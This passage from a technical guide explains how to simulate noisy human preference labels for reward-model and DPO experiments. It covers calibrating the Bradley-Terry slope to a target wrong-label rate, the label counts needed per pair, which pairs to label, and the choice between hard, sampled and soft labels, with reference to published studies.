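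The gaps used to set the slope must come from the pairs that will receive labels. If the experimenter calibrates on all six pairs but labels only the best response against the worst, a slope of 1.22 gives 5% wrong labels instead of 20%. Removing close pairs after setting the slope causes the same problem.

The last step is to draw the labels and check how often the lower-scoring response is preferred. With 10,000 labels and a target error rate of 20%, the standard error of the measured rate is at most 0.4 percentage points. A result of 23% would point to a mistake in the code, such as applying the slope twice or calibrating on the wrong pairs.

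### A closed form for Gaussian errors

When both the gaps and the annotator's errors are Gaussian, the wrong-label rate has a simple formula. Let the gaps have mean 0 and standard deviation $s_\Delta$, and let the annotator add an independent error with mean 0 and standard deviation $s_e$ to each gap, which gives the probit link. Write the gap as $s_\Delta U$ and the error as $s_e V$, where $U$ and $V$ are independent standard Gaussian variables. The label is wrong when the gap and the perceived gap $s_\Delta U + s_e V$ have opposite signs.

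Now treat $(U,V)$ as a point on a plane. Such points are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the probability of a wedge with its tip at the origin is its angle divided by $2\pi$. For positive $U$, the label is wrong when $V/U < -s_\Delta/s_e$. This condition describes a wedge next to the downward vertical axis, with an angle of $\arctan(s_e/s_\Delta)$. A wedge of the same size on the opposite side covers negative $U$. Together they give

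$$W = \frac{2\arctan(s_e/s_\Delta)}{2\pi} = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{s_e}{s_\Delta}\right).$$

If the errors are as spread out as the gaps, the angle is $\pi/4$ and exactly 25% of the labels are wrong. An error rate of $W$ requires errors with spread $s_e = s_\Delta\tan(\pi W)$, where $s_\Delta$ is the spread of the gaps. For a 10% error rate, the errors must be about a third as spread out as the gaps.

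The formula also works with scores in place of gaps. If each score has independent noise, the noise in the gap is $\sqrt{2}$ times larger than the noise in each score. The spread of the gaps between independently sampled responses is also $\sqrt{2}$ times larger than the spread of the scores, so the two factors cancel. Adding noise to each score with the same standard deviation as the scores therefore also gives 25% wrong labels.

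This geometry also helps with choosing a target. Researchers rarely know how often human labels are wrong, but they often know how often two people agree. If two annotators make independent errors of the same size, they disagree on a fraction

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{s_\Delta^2}{s_\Delta^2+s_e^2}\right)$$

of the pairs. With errors as spread out as the gaps, this is one third, compared with a wrong-label rate of one quarter. The rate of disagreement is higher because each annotator can make the mistake. Annotators who agree on 75% of pairs would each be wrong on about 18%, so an experimenter who sets the wrong-label rate to 25% in this case makes the simulated annotators worse than the real ones. The calculation treats all disagreement as error, however, and people also disagree because they want different things.

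### Wrong-label rates for the logistic link

The logistic link has no such closed form, but numerical integration is easy. For Gaussian gaps, the wrong-label rate depends only on the variance of the scaled gap $k\Delta$:

| Variance of kΔ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 32.5% | 27.5% | 22.2% | 17.2% | 15.7% | 11.7% |

Sun and colleagues published a similar calculation, but their percentages need a correction. They consider two responses sampled independently for one prompt, each with a Gaussian score of variance $v$. For $k^2v$ equal to 1, 2, 4 and 10 (they write the slope as $\beta$), they report that 67.5%, 72.5%, 77.8% and 84.3% of the labels are correct. The difference between two independent scores has variance $2v$, so the scaled gap has variance $2k^2v$. Their derivation and density formula use this variance, but their printed percentages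 match a variance of $k^2v$.

With the factor of two restored, the correct shares are 72.5%, 77.8%, 82.8% and 88.3%. Someone who standardises the scores to a variance of 1 and uses a slope of 1 will therefore get 27.5% wrong labels, not the 32.5% that the published figures suggest. The error does not affect Sun and colleagues' conclusion from the example that more careful annotators and more varied responses improve the labels in the same way.

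For setting a slope, it is more convenient to start from the target:

| Target wrong-label rate | 5% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic link: slope × standard deviation of gaps | 10.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1.66 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| Gaussian errors: $s_e/s_\Delta$ | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.38 | 3.08 |

For wrong-label rates below about 10%, the rate is roughly 0.55 divided by the product of the slope and the standard deviation of the gaps. Going from 10% to 5% wrong labels therefore requires doubling the slope. At these rates, nearly all errors come from pairs with gaps close to zero. Doubling the slope halves the width of the region in which errors are likely, and so halves the number of pairs in it.

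Both tables assume Gaussian gaps, and real gaps can produce more or fewer wrong labels than Gaussian ones. The six gaps in the running example have a mean square of 2.17. Gaussian gaps with that mean square would give 27% wrong labels at $k=1$, but these six give 24% because none is very close to zero. The tables are useful for a first guess and for checking published numbers, but the final slope should come from the measured gaps.

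Some papers describe the noise by a temperature $T$, the inverse of the slope. Doubling the temperature halves the scaled gap, which replaces the odds of a correct label by their square root. A pair with a 90% chance of a correct label has odds of 9 to 1, so after doubling they are 3 to 1, or 75%. The average over many pairs falls less. If 90% of all labels are correct and the gaps are Gaussian, doubling the temperature reduces the share to about 82%, because pairs with very large gaps are still almost always labeled correctly and the closest pairs were already near 50%.

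### Scales in published experiments

Sun and colleagues varied the slope directly, using values of 0.5, 0.7, 1, 3, 5 and 10. They reported error rates from 38% down to 5%, a range they consider realistic for human annotators. Gaussian gaps with a standard deviation of about 1.2 would reproduce both ends of this range to within a percentage point, and would give about 30% wrong labels at Sun and colleagues' default slope of 1. The raw gaps of Aouad and colleagues gave 33.6% wrong labels, which would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.9. This comparison is rough, since neither set of gaps is necessarily Gaussian.

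Another way is to fix the average preference probability and let the scale follow. This was necessary in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, where the experimenters needed labels for imagined trajectories but their original reward function only worked on real ones. They therefore fitted a new reward function to the error-free ranking of 500 real trajectories. This fit does not determine a scale, because once the ranking is correct, scaling up all the scores always reduces the loss. So they rescaled the reward until the mean preference probability on the real trajectories was 0.9, which corresponds to about 10% wrong labels.

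That 10% error rate applies to pairs of real trajectories, but the method labeled pairs of imagined ones. It drew their feature values at random within estimated ranges, considered only pairs that differed in at most two features, and picked those on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. The reward gaps in these pairs can be quite different from those in the real pairs. If the models disagree most about pairs with small gaps, as seems likely, the actual error rate was above 10%. Measuring the gaps again on the selected pairs would show whether it was.

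A noise level without a reward scale is harder to interpret. In a synthetic test, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, used a linear reward $w^\top x$ with 20 features and Bradley-Terry labels with an annotator noise of 0.5. The wrong-label rate at this noise level depends on the length of the weight vector $w$. If the features are independent with variance 1, the gaps have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$ times that length. The table shows the results for two common ways of choosing $w$ and two readings of "noise of 0.5":

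| | Length of w = 1 | 20 standard Gaussian weights (length about 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian error of 0.5 added to the gap | 11% | 2.5% |
| Logistic link with temperature 0.5 (k = 2) | 17% | 4% |

The same value of 0.5 can therefore produce anywhere from 2.5% to 17% wrong labels. For 30% of the labels to be wrong, the gaps would need a standard deviation of only 0.36 with the Gaussian error, or 0.6 with the logistic link. The difference matters because this experiment compared training on 50 labelled pairs with training on 5,000 labels from a biased but otherwise error-free teacher, and the usefulness of the 50 labels depends on how many are wrong.

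### Normalising within a prompt or across the dataset

The method so far rescales all the gaps by a single number. Another option is to divide each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation across that prompt's responses. Both methods can give the same average error rate, but they distribute the errors differently across prompts.

Suppose half the pairs come from hard prompts, where the responses are similar in quality and the reward gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other half come from easy prompts, where the standard deviation is 2. The target is 25% wrong labels with a logistic link.

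| | Slope on hard prompts | Slope on easy prompts | Wrong labels, hard | Wrong labels, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scale for the dataset | 1.7 | 1.7 | 35% | 15% |
| Separate scale for each prompt | 3.3 | 0.83 | 25% | 25% |

With one scale for the whole dataset, a given gap always has the same label probability. Hard prompts then get more wrong labels, as one would expect if people find it difficult to tell similar answers apart. With a separate scale for each prompt, the simulated annotator is more sensitive on hard prompts. A gap of 0.5 produces a correct label 84% of the time on a hard prompt and 60% on an easy one. Per-prompt scaling would suit annotators who judge each answer relative to the others shown. With this scaling, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model for the normalised rewards, so a reward model that fits them perfectly will show equally large differences on hard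 and easy prompts, even though the gold rewards do not.

For most simulations, one scale for the whole dataset is better because the labels then still measure the gold reward. Separate scales for each prompt make sense when the experimenter wants the same error rate on every prompt, for example to test whether some prompts are more useful for training than others.

The Gaussian table also gives the wrong slope for the mixture of prompts. The root mean square of all the gaps is 1.46, so for a target error rate of 25% the table gives a slope of $1.66/1.46 = 1.14$. The actual error rate at that slope is 30%. A few large gaps from the easy prompts raise the root mean square, while most of the errors come from the many small gaps on the hard prompts.

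Using a separate scale for each prompt also requires enough responses per prompt. With only two, the standard deviation of the scores is the gap divided by $\sqrt{2}$, so every normalised gap equals $\sqrt{2}$, whatever the original scores were. Every pair then has the same chance of a wrong label, as in a simulation with a constant flip rate. With a handful of responses, one outlier can greatly change the normalised gaps between the others. If response D in the running example scored −5 instead of −0.5, the standard deviation would rise from 1.04 to 3.22, and the normalised gap between A and B would fall from 0.77 to 0.25.

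Calculating one standard deviation from all the scores in the dataset causes a different problem, because it overstates the gaps between responses to the same prompt. Differences between prompts' average scores add to the overall spread but cancel within each pair. Suppose the scores for each prompt have a variance of 1 and the prompt averages also have a variance of 1, so the scores in the whole dataset have a variance of 2. An experimenter who treats two responses to the same prompt as independent draws from this pool would expect gaps with a variance of 4, and 22% wrong labels at $k=1$. The actual gaps have a variance of 2, and 27.5% of the labels are wrong.

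The larger variance would be correct if each pair combined responses to two different prompts. Sun and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian scores, such pairs have gaps at least as large on average as pairs from one prompt. They also show that the labels are at least as accurate on average under two conditions. The score distributions for all prompts must have the same symmetric, single-peaked shape, though their centres and widths can differ, and the probability of a correct label must rise with the size of the gap at a decreasing rate. The logistic link meets the second condition. However, the gain depends on the differences between prompt averages reflecting real differences in quality. A gold reward model trained only on pairs from the same prompt has an arbitrary zero point for each prompt, so part of a large gap between responses to two prompts may be unrelated to quality. Subtracting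 each prompt's average removes these offsets, but it also removes any real difference between the prompts, and in the example above it returns the variance of the gaps to 2.

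## Choosing which pairs to label, and how many

Labels can show which of two responses has the higher gold reward and how large the gap is. Some uses need only the order. A system that samples several responses and returns the one with the highest predicted reward makes the same choice whether the best response leads by 0.1 or by 10. The usual RLHF objective also depends on the size of the gap, because its optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 0.8 multiplies the odds by 2.2 and a gap of 2.5 multiplies them by 12. Learning the order and learning the size of the gap require different slopes and different numbers of labels.

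### Labels needed for the order

Suppose an experimenter draws $n$ independent labels for one pair and goes with the majority. Each label is correct with probability $p = \sigma(k|\Delta|)$. The majority is wrong only if the share of correct labels falls from its expected value $p$ to one half or below. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, gives

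$$\Pr(\text{majority wrong}) \le e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2} = e^{-n(2p-1)^2/2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to the allowed chance of error $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{(2p-1)^2}.$$

This many labels are always enough, and usually more than enough. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* supplies a limit from the other side. If the gap is known to be either $+\Delta$ or $-\Delta$, no method can tell which with error probability $\delta$ from fewer than

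$$\frac{2(1-2\delta)^2}{k\Delta\,\tanh(k\Delta/2)}$$

labels. For $\delta = 0.05$ the numbers are:

| Probability of a correct label | Minimum for any method | Exact requirement for a majority vote | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | 67 | 150 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 9 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

When the gap is small, these counts grow with the inverse square of the scaled gap, so halving either the gap or the slope quadruples them. In the running example with $k=1$, the bound is 9 labels for A against D and 271 for B against C. A larger scaled gap always helps here, and once it exceeds 2.94, a single label is correct at least 95% of the time.

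### Labels needed for the size

The Fisher information of a label measures how precisely we can use the label to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the reward gap. It is the expected square of the derivative of the label's log-probability with respect to that quantity. The information is high when a small change in the gap would noticeably change the label probabilities.

Let $c = 1$ if the label favours the first response and $c = 0$ otherwise. The log-probability of the label is $c\log p + (1-c)\log(1-p)$, where $p = \sigma(k\Delta)$. Since $dp/d\Delta = k\,p(1-p)$, the derivative simplifies to $k(c-p)$. The variance of $c$ is $p(1-p)$, so the Fisher information about the gap is

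$$\mathcal{I}(\Delta) = k^2\,p(1-p).$$

Information from independent labels adds up, and the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly one over the square root of the total. As a share of the gap itself, the error is

$$\frac{\text{standard error}}{\Delta} \approx \frac{1}{k\Delta\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

With the gap $\Delta$ fixed and the slope $k$ varying, the error is smallest when $u^2p(1-p)$ is largest, where $u = k\Delta$. Setting the derivative of that expression's logarithm to zero gives $2/u = 2p-1$, which holds at $u \approx 2.4$ and $p \approx 0.92$. At that point $u^2p(1-p)$ is 0.439, so a standard error of 10% requires $100/0.439 \approx 230$ labels.

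| Scaled gap kΔ | Correct labels | Labels for the order (bound, 5% error) | Labels for the size (10% standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% | 271 | 4,500 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 100 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 29 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 9 | 230 |
| 4 | 98% | 7 | 350 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 7 | 1,100 |

Labels on near-tied pairs provide little information about the relative size of the reward gap, because a proportional change in a small gap barely changes the share of correct labels. At a scaled gap of 0.3, making the gap 10% larger raises that share from 57.4% to 58.2%, a difference that takes thousands of labels to detect.

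When the scaled gap is large, almost every label is correct, so the gap's size can be estimated only from the number of wrong labels. At a scaled gap of 6, the 1,100 labels contain about three wrong ones on average. If there are none, the best-fitting gap is infinite, so the formula is too optimistic at this gap. At 2.4, the 230 labels contain about 19 wrong ones, which is enough to estimate the error rate.

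If the goal is a small error in reward units rather than a small percentage error, near-ties are the best pairs to label, because $p(1-p)$ is largest for a tie when the slope is fixed. For example, these labels can show that two responses differ by less than 0.2 without showing whether the gap is 0.05 or 0.1.

A dataset contains gaps of many sizes, but the same slope applies to all of them. For Gaussian gaps, the average of $u^2p(1-p)$ is largest when the slope times the standard deviation of the gaps is about 2.7. At that slope, roughly 18% of the labels are wrong. An experimenter who wants a reward model to learn the sizes of gaps should therefore leave a fair number of errors in the labels.

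### When the learner does not know the slope

These counts assume that the learner knows $k$. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows what happens otherwise. With both $\Delta$ and $k$ unknown, the Fisher information becomes a matrix:

$$p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix} k^2 & k\Delta \\ k\Delta & \Delta^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix's two rows are proportional, so labels on a single pair, no matter how many there are, determine only $k\Delta$, the product of the slope and the reward gap. For example, an even split of labels may mean that the responses are equally good, or that one is much better but the annotator cannot tell. This ambiguity does little harm if the slope is the same for every pair, because the learned rewards are then the gold rewards multiplied by $k$.

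Slopes that vary between pairs can do more damage. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and annotators compare A with B at a slope of 0.4, A with C at 0.2 and B with C at 2. The scaled gaps are 0.4, 0.4 and 2, and the majority is right on all three pairs. Yet a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of the three comparisons ranks B above A, even with unlimited data. The model ranks A first if the B–C comparisons are left out, even though they have the most accurate labels.

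Response times can supply information that labels lack about the size of a difference. The paper analyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The slopes fitted to individual participants ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. (One bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.) The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, because people took 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the largest gaps. Judging angles is much simpler than judging text, but annotation platforms could record response times at little cost.

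### From single pairs to a reward model

People don't usually label each pair hundreds of times to train a reward model. Sun and colleagues note that scoring $N$ responses separately would take at least on the order of $N\log N$ random comparisons, while preference datasets often have only $N/2$. That few can be enough to train a reward model because every pair provides evidence about the same features of the text.

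In one example, the gold reward is a weighted sum of 20 independent features with variance 1, the weight vector has length 1, and the experimenter labels 10,000 pairs once each with $k=1$. A learner that knows the reward has this form can estimate each weight with a standard error of about 0.017, compared with a typical weight of 0.22. Its predicted gap for a new pair then has a standard error of about 0.11, compared with typical gaps of around 1.4. Estimating the gap for one typical pair this precisely from its own labels alone would take about 550 labels.

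The per-pair counts therefore indicate how much each label contributes, and a dataset does not have to meet them for every pair. How far a reward model can reduce the number of labels needed depends on how well its features match the gold reward. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as labels accumulate, provided the reward is smooth enough. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their error bound shrinks like $n^{-s/(s+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of labels, $s$ describes the smoothness of the reward, and $d$ is the number of embedding dimensions. With $s = 10$ and $d = 1{,}000$, halving the bound takes $2^{101}$ times as many labels, so the theorem shows that the method works with enough labels but does not help in choosing a dataset size.

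### Evidence on large and small gaps

Researchers have tested which pairs produce better models, and their results seem to conflict. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt they chose seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those with scores closest to the mean $\mu$ and to one and two standard deviations $\sigma$ above and below it. For each of four starting models, they trained a separate policy with DPO on each of the 21 kinds of pair these seven positions form, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred.

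The usual practice of pairing the best response with the worst did not improve with more samples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions, was 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt and 42.0% with 400. The untrained model scored 23.8%. These are the results at 400 samples when the preferred response was always the best one:

| Position of the rejected response | Worst | μ − 2σ | μ − σ | μ | μ + σ | μ + 2σ |
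|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 42.0% | 49.1% | 48.3% | 48.2% | 42.3% | 28.4% |

Xiao and colleagues emphasise choosing a rejected response with a reward of $\mu-2\sigma$. The table supports a looser rule, since anything from $\mu-2\sigma$ to $\mu$ works about equally well and only the extremes do badly. In practice, they use the lowest-reward response of five random samples, which for Gaussian rewards is on average only about $1.2\sigma$ below the mean.

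It is less clear why the worst response works so badly as the rejected one. Xiao and colleagues argue that the loss saturates at very large gaps, leaving little to learn. However, their argument uses the gold reward gap, while the DPO loss uses the policy's own scaled log-ratio gap, which is zero for every pair at the start of training. The size of the gap is also an unlikely cause. With Gaussian rewards, the worst of 400 responses would lie about $3\sigma$ below the mean, so moving the rejected response from $\mu-2\sigma$ to the worst response would shift it by only about one standard deviation, yet this lowered performance by seven points. Moving it two standard deviations the other way, to $\mu$, lowered performance by one point. The lowest-scoring responses may instead be unusual failures that a policy learns to avoid without learning much else. This would fit the training loss, which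 was lowest for best-against-worst pairs.

A wide gap often comes with a better preferred response, and Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tried to separate the two. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs from UltraFeedback, with a 27-billion-parameter reward model scoring the responses. When they kept the preferred responses and changed only the rejected ones, the gap had little effect:

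| Average score of preferred response | Average gap | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |

With the gap held at about 3.5, raising the average score of the preferred responses from −5.15 to −2.98 lifted the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. The rejected responses improved by a similar amount. In another test, where the rejected responses came from the policy as it trained, DPO reached 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for training the model only to imitate the preferred responses. Most of the benefit apparently came from imitating good responses.

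In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that small gaps are best. They took four existing datasets of labelled pairs, computed the implicit reward gap for every pair, and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest values. The implicit reward gap is $\beta$ times the log-ratio gap of a separate model already trained with DPO. Reward models trained on the selected pairs scored 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points higher on the RewardBench test than models trained on a random 10%, but the full dataset gave a better total score in three of the four cases. On one dataset, Skywork, the selected pairs reduced accuracy on reasoning questions from 83.5% to 61.4%, which was below the random subset's 63.4%. Policies trained with DPO on the selected pairs beat those trained on random pairs by about one point.

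These studies measure different gaps and choose from different pools. Xiao and colleagues create new pairs using gold scores. When both responses are excellent, DPO still trains the policy away from one of them, which explains why pairing the best response with one at $\mu+2\sigma$ works poorly. Qi and colleagues select from pairs that already have labels. A small implicit gap means the pair is hard for the selecting model, which can happen even when the gold gap is large. They also judge reward models partly by their accuracy on difficult comparisons, while the other two studies mainly evaluate the text a policy writes.

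Qi and colleagues' rule can favor wrong labels when the simulated labels are noisy. It selects pairs with the lowest signed gap, which is the selecting model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one. Pairs whose labels contradict the model's scores come first. If 20% of the sampled labels are wrong and the selecting model has learned the gold reward perfectly, every wrongly labeled pair has a negative gap and every correctly labeled pair has a positive one, so the lowest 10% are all wrongly labeled. Ranking by absolute gap avoids this but selects near-ties, about 46% of which would have wrong labels if the gaps are Gaussian.

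This problem may appear in the published results. On SHP, a dataset of human preferences, reducing the selection from 10% to 5% of pairs lowered the RewardBench score from 70.6% to 62.8%, even though 5% was still about 19,000 pairs. A high rate of wrong labels among the pairs with the lowest gaps would cause such a drop, but Qi and colleagues did not test for it.

### Covering the differences that affect the policy

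One can also choose pairs before any labels exist. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) consider a team that can easily generate many responses but can obtain only $n$ labels. They look for the distribution $D$ over pairs that brings a DPO policy closest to the best policy.

For each pair, let $g$ be the gradient of the policy's scaled log-ratio gap with respect to its parameters. It shows which parameters a label on that pair can inform. Averaging $gg^\top$ over the chosen pairs gives a matrix $\Sigma_D$. A second matrix $I$, the Fisher information of the policy itself, shows which parameters most affect the responses it writes. Under their assumptions, the policy's expected shortfall lies between two constant multiples of

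$$\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}\!\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $\dagger$ denotes a generalised inverse and tr the sum of the diagonal entries. The shortfall is small when the labels cover the parameters that matter. Both matrices depend on the unknown best policy, so Han and colleagues compute them for the reference model instead.

In the running example, suppose the policy can set each response's probability freely and starts with all four equally likely. The trace is then proportional to the average variance of the estimated gap between two responses drawn from the policy. Comparing A with each of the other three takes 1.5 times as many labels to reach the same average variance as spreading the labels over all six pairs, because gaps such as the one between B and C must be calculated from two separate estimates. Comparing only A with D leaves B and C undetermined, no matter how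 many labels there are.

The formula has no factor of $p(1-p)$ because Han and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded, which lets them absorb the factor into the constants. Their criterion therefore doesn't account for whether a high slope has made most labels nearly certain. In a simulation, the experimenter knows $p$ for each pair and could restore the factor by weighting each $gg^\top$ by $p(1-p)$.

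In simulations with small reward differences, designs based on the reference model did almost as well as designs based on the true best policy, and both beat uniform sampling. Drawing pairs in proportion to the reference model's probabilities did poorly because it concentrated the labels on a few common responses. Han and colleagues also trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews with only 175 labelled pairs. Their selection method gave higher reward at the same distance from the reference model, both when choosing among 1,000 prompts and when choosing two of eight responses to a prompt.

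On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the method selected 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 pairs. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, policies trained on the selected pairs won more often than policies trained on arbitrary pairs. The language-model tests compare the method only with arbitrary selection, so they don't show whether it beats choosing pairs by reward gap.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

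All the pairs so far contain two responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues don't consider this restriction inherently better. Their reward model computes a score from an embedding of the prompt and response together, so its loss works equally well when the two prompts differ. Under the conditions described earlier, pairs with different prompts have larger reward gaps on average, and so more accurate labels.

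More accurate labels are better evidence of which response scores higher, but they can be weaker evidence of the size of the gap. In the earlier example where prompt averages vary as much as the scores within a prompt, the average of $p(1-p)$ at $k=1$ is 0.182 for pairs from one prompt and 0.151 for pairs from two. A label on a cross-prompt pair therefore carries, on average, about a sixth less information about that pair's gap. But responses to different prompts usually differ in more features, so one label provides evidence about more of the reward model's weights. Which effect is larger depends on the data.

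The choice of pairs also depends on how the reward model will be used. In this example, half the variance of a cross-prompt gap comes from differences between prompt averages. A reward model that learns these differences may predict cross-prompt labels accurately without getting better at ranking answers to the same prompt, which is the ability that matters for training a policy. A fair test would train one reward model on cross-prompt pairs and another on an equal number of same-prompt pairs, then evaluate both on same-prompt pairs.

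Standard DPO cannot use cross-prompt pairs. Its loss relies on $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancelling between two responses to the same prompt. When the responses have different prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$, a term $\beta\log\frac{Z(x_1)}{Z(x_2)}$ remains, which is impractical to compute.

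## Drawing the label: highest score, random draw or soft label

Once the experimenter has chosen the pairs, the link function and the slope, each pair has a probability $p$ that the first response is preferred. The last choice is how to turn $p$ into a label. With hard labels, the response with the higher gold reward is always marked as preferred. With sampled labels, the preferred response is drawn at random, and the first response is chosen with probability $p$. A soft label is $p$ itself. Sampled and soft labels give the same expected loss, but a soft label contains far more information than a real annotator's choice.

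### Code for the three options

In this pseudocode, a label of 1 means that response a wins and 0 means that response b wins.

```
generator = random_generator(seed)

for each prompt and pair (a, b):
    if generator.uniform() < 0.5:
        swap a and b
    gap = gold(prompt, a) - gold(prompt, b)
    p = sigmoid(k * gap)
    u = generator.uniform()

    hard label:     1 if gap > 0, 0 if gap < 0
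                    (if gap = 0: 1 if u < 0.5, otherwise 0)
    sampled label:  1 if u < p, otherwise 0
    soft label:     p

    training file:  prompt, a, b, label
    private file:   pair id, gap, p, u

private file:       seed, k, version of the gold reward model
```

The swap keeps a response's position from revealing its quality. If the pairing code always puts the higher-scoring response first, every hard label is 1. A reward model that scores each response separately cannot exploit this, because its loss on (a, b) with label 1 equals its loss on (b, a) with label 0. A model that reads both responses together can learn to always pick the first. Swapping is also useful in evaluation. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) randomly swapped the two responses before showing them to an AI judge. The swap has to come before the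 label is assigned, because swapping afterwards without changing the label reverses about half the labels and leaves no preference to learn.

The seed reproduces the labels only if the pairs come in the same order. Storing the random number $u$ for each pair is safer, because filtering or reordering the pairs then leaves their labels unchanged. Stored numbers also make slopes easier to compare. If an experimenter raises the slope from 1 to 3 and reuses them, 21% of the labels on pair AC change, all from wrong to correct. With fresh random numbers, 27% would change, some from correct to wrong.

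In the running example, A beats C with a gap of 1.1, so $p = 0.75$ at $k = 1$. With A in first position, the three options give:

| Kind of label | Label for AC | Loss of a model that predicts 0.75 | Prediction with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | always 1 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Sampled | 1 in 75% of draws, 0 in 25% | 0.29 or 1.39, on average 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Soft | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

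With soft labels, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.56 on this pair, so a training loss well above zero does not necessarily mean that training failed. With hard labels, the loss keeps falling as the predicted gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

### Why sampled and soft labels have the same expected loss

Let $c$ be the label and $q$ the model's predicted probability that the first response wins. The cross-entropy, which is the reward-model loss from earlier written for any label between 0 and 1, is

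$$\ell(c,q) = -c\log q-(1-c)\log(1-q).$$

For a fixed prediction this is a straight-line function of $c$, so its average over random labels depends only on the average label. A sampled label has an average of $p$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(c,q)] = -p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q) = \ell(p,q).$$

The right-hand side is the loss with the soft label. Summed over all pairs, the expected loss with sampled labels equals the soft-label loss for all model parameters, so the same parameters minimise both. For a single pair, the minimum is at $q = p$. The argument also covers DPO, where $q$ comes from the policy's scaled log-ratio gap. Kim and colleagues write the DPO loss this way, weighting the loss for each possible label by that label's probability.

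Sampling only adds variance. The derivative of the loss with respect to the predicted gap is $q-c$ for a sampled label and $q-p$ for a soft one. Both have the same average, and the variance of the sampled version is $p(1-p)$. Averaging $m$ independent draws reduces it to

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{m}.$$

For AC, the variance of one sampled label is 0.19. An untrained model predicts $q = 0.5$, so the soft label always gives a derivative of −0.25, which raises A's score relative to C's. A sampled label gives −0.5 three times out of four. The fourth time it gives +0.5, which moves the scores in the wrong direction. The variance is largest for near-ties (0.24 for BC) and smallest for clear cases (0.07 for AD).

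Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove the same equality for any number of categories and test it on CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 small images that many people had sorted into ten categories. They trained an image classifier either on the full distribution of people's answers or on one answer drawn from it anew in each epoch (one pass through the training data). The cross-entropy on new images was 0.510 with soft labels and 0.505 with sampled ones, a difference well within chance variation. Training on the majority answer, the counterpart of a hard label, gave 0.728. As the formula predicts, the extra variance was greater for images that people disagreed about more, with a correlation of 0.94 between disagreement about an image and the variance of its gradient.

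### When sampled labels are the better choice

The equality holds for the average over all possible draws, but a real dataset contains only one set of draws. The parameters that best fit this set differ from those that best fit the soft labels, and the difference can be large.

A soft label contains the reward gap, because its log-odds equal the scaled gap, which is 1.1 for AC. In the earlier example with a reward built from 20 features, 10,000 sampled labels left a standard error of 0.017 on each weight. Soft labels for just 20 pairs would determine all the weights exactly, because each label gives one linear equation in the 20 unknown weights. This requires that no pair's feature differences are a linear combination of the other pairs' differences.

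Ghosh, Yu and colleagues prove a general version for logistic regression in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026). With more examples than features and no redundant features, minimising the loss recovers the true weights from soft labels, but not from one sampled label per example. They also show that the kind of label can affect which training method looks best. Suppose only $s$ of $d$ features matter. With $n$ sampled labels, ordinary gradient descent has a test loss that exceeds the best possible by at least a constant times $(d-1)/n$. Writing each weight as a product of two trainable numbers favours solutions with few nonzero weights, which reduces the excess to about $s\log(d)/n$. With 1,000 features of which five matter, the first expression is about 29 times the second, ignoring constants. An experiment with soft labels would not show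 this advantage, because ordinary gradient descent already finds the exact weights from them.

Sampled labels are therefore the right choice when the simulation must resemble a human dataset with one binary choice per pair. This includes any study of how many comparisons a method needs, how well it copes with wrong labels, or which of two methods works better on human data. Soft labels would make a method appear to need fewer comparisons than it would with human data, and they would remove the wrong labels it is supposed to cope with. Sampled labels are also necessary when the training code accepts only binary labels.

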